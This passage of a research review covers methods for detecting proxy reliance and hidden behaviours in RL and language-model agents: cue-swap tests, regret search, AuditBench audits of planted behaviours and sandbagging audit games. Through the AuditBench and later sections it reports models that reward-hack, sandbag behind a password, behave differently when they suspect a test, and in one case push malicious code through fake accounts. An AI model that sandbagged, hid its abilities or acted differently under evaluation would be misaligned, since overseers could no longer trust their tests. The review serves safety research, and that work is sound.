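ReCCoVER flagged both faulty policies and neither of the two sound ones. With only two policies of each kind, the 95% bounds are a hit rate of at least 22% and a false-alarm rate of at most 78%. Even these bounds may be too optimistic, because the researchers planted the reliance themselves and used ReCCoVER's results to choose which features the corrected policies should use. Testing those policies with ReCCoVER again is therefore a weak check for false alarms.

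The experiments also relied on some prior knowledge of the cue. Gajcin and Dusparic considered only four subsets of features for the taxi and three for the car, and both selections included a subset without the misleading feature. Five features have 32 subsets and six have 64, so a full search would have been feasible here, but the number doubles with each added feature. The researchers also worked out by hand where in the environment the cue was harmful, and they describe the method as exploratory.

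ReCCoVER might miss the proxy in CoinRun even if the agent observed a list of objects. The comparison policies learn in the same training levels as the agent, where the coin is always on the right. Each could therefore also learn to go right, whatever features it can see, because that rule does not require seeing the coin. They would then all fail when the tester moved the coin, and the method would classify the altered level as impossible. This is an untested inference from how the method works. The taxi was an easier case because hiding the passenger's description forced a comparison policy to use the destination.

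### Searching for levels that expose a proxy

Other methods search automatically for environments in which an agent does badly. The clearest connection to proxies is in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who use the search during training. It looks for levels with high regret:

regret = best possible reward on the level − the agent's reward on it

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when it is elsewhere and the agent never reaches it. A search that maximizes regret will therefore favour levels that separate the proxy from the goal, even if nobody has specified the proxy. Training on those levels then pushes the agent towards pursuing the cheese. In theory, an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret earns an average reward within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

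In practice, when 1% of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese, but standard training did not. The methods failed when such levels were too rare for the search to find. If there were none to begin with, a search that edited levels could still succeed, but only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

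The same kind of search could be used to test a finished agent, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not do this. It would require a good estimate of the best possible reward. One of their estimators uses the highest reward the agent has ever obtained on the level. If a finished agent never reaches the cheese on some level, its highest and current rewards there are both zero, so its estimated regret is also zero. The search would then miss the levels that reveal the proxy. With keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training, probably because of a similar problem, since agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance on the revealing levels. An exact solver avoided this problem but requires a game simple enough to solve.

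Other searches do start from an already trained agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which generates a varied set of difficult situations for trained agents. The researchers used it to look for strategic weaknesses in TiZero, a system that plays simulated football with 11 players on each side. Without variety, a search may keep finding versions of the same failure.

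*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to robot policies trained mainly on demonstrations rather than by reward. Its search adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the background colour. The search favours environments in which the robot often fails. To keep them varied, it sorts them by the policy's internal activity at the start of an attempt. With 3,200 attempts for each of three policies, it found hundreds of environments that caused failures, although all three policies succeeded at least 96% of the time on the standard tasks.

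The search tries each environment four times and gives no credit if the robot fails every time, because such environments may be impossible and the researchers wanted successful attempts for further training. But this rule could hide strong reliance on a proxy. A policy that relies completely on a proxy will fail almost every time the proxy and the goal conflict, so the search will discard the most revealing environments. To find proxies, it would be better to have a second policy or a person attempt the task, or to use some other check that it is possible.

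A list of failures also doesn't identify their cause. When Zhao and colleagues tested a policy on a physical robot, the gripper often went to the same empty spot near the bowl it was supposed to grab. They suggest that the policy had learned particular positions from its training data. To confirm this, a tester would have to use the procedure for known cues, varying the bowl's position while keeping everything else fixed.

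### Cues that nobody separates

All these tests can distinguish only between features that a person or a search program has separated. If an agent fails on 1% of the levels that a generator can produce, 299 independently drawn levels give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But no number of episodes will reveal a failure that occurs only on levels the generator never produces. For example, moving the coin shows whether an agent prefers the right-hand side, but not whether it would abandon the coin for a yellow gem. Moving the coin also didn't show whether the agent was heading right or towards the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out.

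A tester can start by listing everything that stayed the same whenever the agent earned reward in training. In CoinRun, the list would include the coin's colour and shape, its position at the end of the level, the wall beside it and the agent's starting point on the left. The tester can vary these features one at a time and then in combination, since an agent may respond to either of two redundant cues. There are soon too many combinations to test, since ten features with two settings each give 1,024. The list can also omit features that people do not notice, such as the colour channels in the maze result. A person looking at the maze sees a yellow line and would have little reason to test its red and green components separately.

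## Language-model agents: cue swaps and audits

An agent built on a language model observes mostly text, so a tester can edit one line of a prompt to add or remove a suspected cue without changing the task. This is hard in a game, where moving the coin also changes the route to it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested agents this way after training them with reinforcement learning to use software tools.

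### Needless searches on math problems

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and gave it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, which often require a search, and half were math problems, which often require computation. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so needless tool calls did not reduce it.

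They then attached a cue to every question in one half. In the main experiment, the cue went on the factual questions and was one of three pieces of text: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]", or an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. None of these affects whether a question needs a search, but in training, an agent that searched whenever it saw the cue could earn as much reward as one that searched whenever a question needed it.

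To separate the two, the researchers gave each agent math problems, each one with and without the cue. Their measure is

Δ = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without the cue)

Searching the web doesn't help with these problems, so a large positive Δ means the cue is causing needless searches. The evaluation used new problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of easier word problems that the agents had not trained on. It also included agents trained on the same questions without any cue.

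| Cue in training | Test problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Δ | Δ after training without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
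| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |

All three cues had a clear effect. The design is strong because the question is identical in both versions and the last column shows how much the same text affects an agent trained without it.

A developer who looked only at answer accuracy would have missed the cue that caused the most needless searches. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points, but the agent's accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. An agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. On this test, the cues that caused more needless searches lowered accuracy less. The "[REFERENCE]" tag caused about half as many needless searches as the web-index label and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, while the answer tags caused the fewest and lowered it by 11.8 points.

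### Why only one tool was affected

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. In training, they added cues that suggested programming, such as a notebook cell header, to the math problems, then counted Python calls on factual questions. The cues made little difference. Δ ranged from −0.3 to +5.2 points, about the same as in agents trained without a cue.

Their explanation is that an agent forms a shortcut to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the math problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent had therefore learned to use search well, but not Python.

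The cue's meaning was another possible explanation, so they swapped the cues. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions, Δ for searches on math problems was at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. When they attached the search cues to the math problems, Δ for Python calls on factual questions was at most 2.2 points. A strong effect thus seemed to need both a tool the agent had mastered and a cue that suggested that tool.

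The evidence for the first condition is weaker than the evidence for the second. Search was the only tool the agents mastered, so some other difference between search and Python might explain the result. Training an agent until it used Python well, then checking whether the programming cues began to work, would test this more directly. If the researchers are right, though, a developer who tests an agent early in training and finds no shortcut should repeat the test after the agent improves.

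The researchers also varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual. At 100%, 90% and 80%, Δ on DeepMath was 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was 1.4 and 2.1. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, whereas here the agent still relied on the shortcut when 20% of the tagged questions were math problems. A likely reason is that an agent loses reward when it runs past the coin but usually not when it searches needlessly. The researchers trained one agent at each setting, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may be partly due to chance.

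When the researchers deducted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, Δ fell to 0.3 points or less for all three search cues. The second model's instructions did not mention the cues. A developer could therefore use a similar judge to look for overused tools without suspecting any particular cue, but could not tell from the number of unnecessary calls what was causing them.

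### Setting a threshold

To judge an agent by Δ, a developer needs to know how large Δ gets in sound agents. On the math problems, Δ was at most 1.8 points in agents trained without a cue and at least 7.7 points in agents trained with a search cue, so a threshold of 5 points would separate the two groups.

The same threshold would fail for Python. On 2Wiki, a set of factual questions that require combining several facts, an agent trained without a cue used Python 11.1% of the time when a programming cue was present and 5.8% when it was absent. This 5.3-point difference would be enough to flag the agent. (The study lists the same rates for two different cues, so one pair may be a copying error.) It is debatable whether this would be a false alarm. Before any reinforcement learning, the language model already had a Δ of 3.1 points on this test, probably because it associated code-like text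 with running code. An agent whose behaviour changes with the cue relies on it to some extent, even if nobody planted the association.

A developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each tool and each set of test questions. The choice of questions also affects whether the test catches a faulty agent. A threshold of 15 points would classify the agent trained with answer tags as faulty on DeepMath but not on GSM8K, and the agent trained with "[REFERENCE]" as faulty on GSM8K but not on DeepMath.

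Setting the threshold also requires more sound agents than this study had. The study used one random seed per training run. Some of the results for agents trained without a cue are identical on the cue-free questions, so they probably come from a single agent tested with different cues. If the table's last column represents only two agents, the absence of false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

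A developer could simply train 19 agents without the cue and use the highest Δ among them as the threshold. By the same reasoning as for Denain and Steinhardt's 12 normal classifiers, a new sound agent would have a 5% chance of exceeding it. At 30 training steps per agent, this is affordable for a model of this size. Training 19 copies of a frontier model would be too expensive, so a developer might have to compare versions of one model before and after a short stage of training.

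### Searching for an unknown behaviour

A cue swap works only if the tester already suspects the cue. Blind audits address the harder case, where the tester has no particular cue in mind. Investigators receive a model with an implanted behaviour and try to identify the behaviour.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit with human teams (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This is encouraging for human investigators, but the audit covered only one faulty model, so it doesn't show what share of faulty models a method would catch. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

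Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, in their AuditBench study. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in a language model by training it either on example conversations that showed the behaviour or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to make the models less likely to confess when asked, which gave 56 models. The investigator could always chat with the model and change the model's general instructions, and in every setup but the first it also had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each setup.

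| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

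The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. It made a large difference, and without it the same three tools were no better than plain conversation. Investigators that had to call the text-continuation tool themselves did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs.

Access to the model's internals helped less. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders and the honesty edit in the table. With the weaker training against confession, audits with these tools found the behaviour in models trained on documents 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. For models trained on conversations, the rates were 34.4% and 33.5%. With the stronger training against confession, audits with internal tools did worse than conversation alone, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on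 documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations.

Despite these averages, internal tools did help in some cases. One model was selectively skeptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. With an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that needed no access to internals. For a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, no internal tool helped, while having the model write user messages led to success in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

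The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. One planted behaviour, writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem, resembles reliance on a proxy more closely than most of the others. The autoencoder highlighted features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed directly at the fault, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. Hilton's team had a similar difficulty with the CoinRun agent, where the features were real but did not lead anyone to the right hypothesis.

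None of AuditBench's 13 setups let the investigator search the model's training data. A developer has that data and could search it for features that always accompanied the rewarded answer, so this is a significant gap for proxy detection. AuditBench therefore can't show whether reading the model's internals would add anything to such a search.

The models may also be easier to audit than models that develop a fault on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network.

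### An audit that included sound models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five language models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify those two. The other three models were sound, so the researchers could also observe false alarms. They contrast this design with the audit by Marks and colleagues.

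Sandbagging in these models also depended on a cue, though it isn't reliance on a proxy. Anyone who knew the password could have detected it with a cue swap, which is how the researchers established which models were sandbagging. They counted a model as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the password was present. The investigators did not have the password.

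In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They flagged one of the two faulty models and all three sound ones, so they judged only one of the five correctly. Clearing every model would have given three correct answers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then identified the faulty model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly.

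With three false alarms out of three, the 95% lower bound on the false-alarm rate is 37%. The first team had made the test deliberately difficult by giving the sound models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A developer's own models would probably cause fewer false alarms, but investigators can still easily mistake other strange behaviour for the behaviour they are looking for. An audit with no sound models, such as AuditBench, would have recorded hits and misses but no false alarms.

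The internal evidence was again mixed. Probes correctly indicated deception in one faulty model across many tests, which reading transcripts had not done, but they also responded to harmless habits of sound models. The most useful method was to train each model on one correct example from a test and see whether its score rose. This restored the full ability of both faulty models, but it sometimes raised the scores of sound models too, so a rise was not proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that they could not estimate error rates with so few models and only one team of investigators.

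### When a model suspects a test

Testing in altered environments assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. This assumption is reasonable for the CoinRun agent, whose training gave it no reason to distinguish a test from an ordinary level, but it is much less safe for the most capable language models.

In a pre-release test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which describes AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still act as usual.

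Anthropic's system card for the model gives a narrower measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without that estimate a developer can't tell whether the test results are too favourable, too harsh or about right.

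Two experiments suggest that the effect can go in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether a model would cheat less if it knew that someone was measuring its behaviour. The task was designed to tempt the model into a shortcut. Adding a single line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop of 27 points is large. An effect like this would cause a test for reliance on a proxy to miss cases.

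Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests, which would cause false alarms, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

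Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with peralice's result. But when they told it what the test was for, its success rate rose or fell substantially depending on whether the description was correct. The line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it also gave away some of the test's purpose. This may explain the conflict, although the models and tasks also differed. If so, whether a model can guess what testers are looking for matters more than whether it recognizes a test.

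Good results are also harder to interpret when models may suspect they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real software developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or the models noticed the test. In separate AISI tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations.

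Cue swaps are probably less vulnerable to this problem than a single test is, because both versions of the prompt look equally like a test. If suspicion makes an agent more careful about all its searches, both search rates fall, and Δ may shrink without disappearing. However, a cue that looks artificial could raise the agent's suspicion in only one version. A developer could reduce this risk by taking real requests from users of an earlier model and adding or removing a cue that occurs naturally in them. *Spurious Tool Use* did not examine suspicion, so this is an inference from the design.

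Another response is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. Monitoring in deployment comes too late to inform the decision to release that model, but it can show how inaccurate similar tests were for earlier models.

### Looking for suspicion inside the model

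Reading a model's internals can reveal suspicion that does not appear in its output, and can let researchers reduce that suspicion and repeat the test.

Unexpressed suspicion appears to be common. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, by Anthropic, states that awareness of being evaluated was significant and that the model did not always put it into words. For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, gives a breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's steps in a conversation:

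| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated by the model only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model stated a suspicion that it was being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the internal method found clear signs of suspicion in 6.8%. But the method missed most of the cases that could be checked, finding clear signs in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated its suspicion (0.3% of all turns). Stated suspicion is an imperfect standard, since a model can mention the possibility of a test without giving it much weight. Even so, these misses are a reason not to treat a lack of internal signs as proof that a model took the situation to be real.

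In the second use, which is closer to an experiment, the researchers locate the internal activity associated with "this is a test", suppress it while the model works through the same scenario, and check whether its behaviour changes. If the model behaved well in the ordinary test but badly with the activity suppressed, its good behaviour probably depended on recognizing the test. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this combination of methods perhaps the most innovative part of the card.

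If nothing changed, the reason might be that the edit was incomplete, since a language model may have several ways of recognizing a test, just as the CoinRun agent had several ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edit could also disturb other abilities, so researchers need to compare it with edits of similar size that are unrelated to testing, like the random vectors that Mini and colleagues added to the maze agent.
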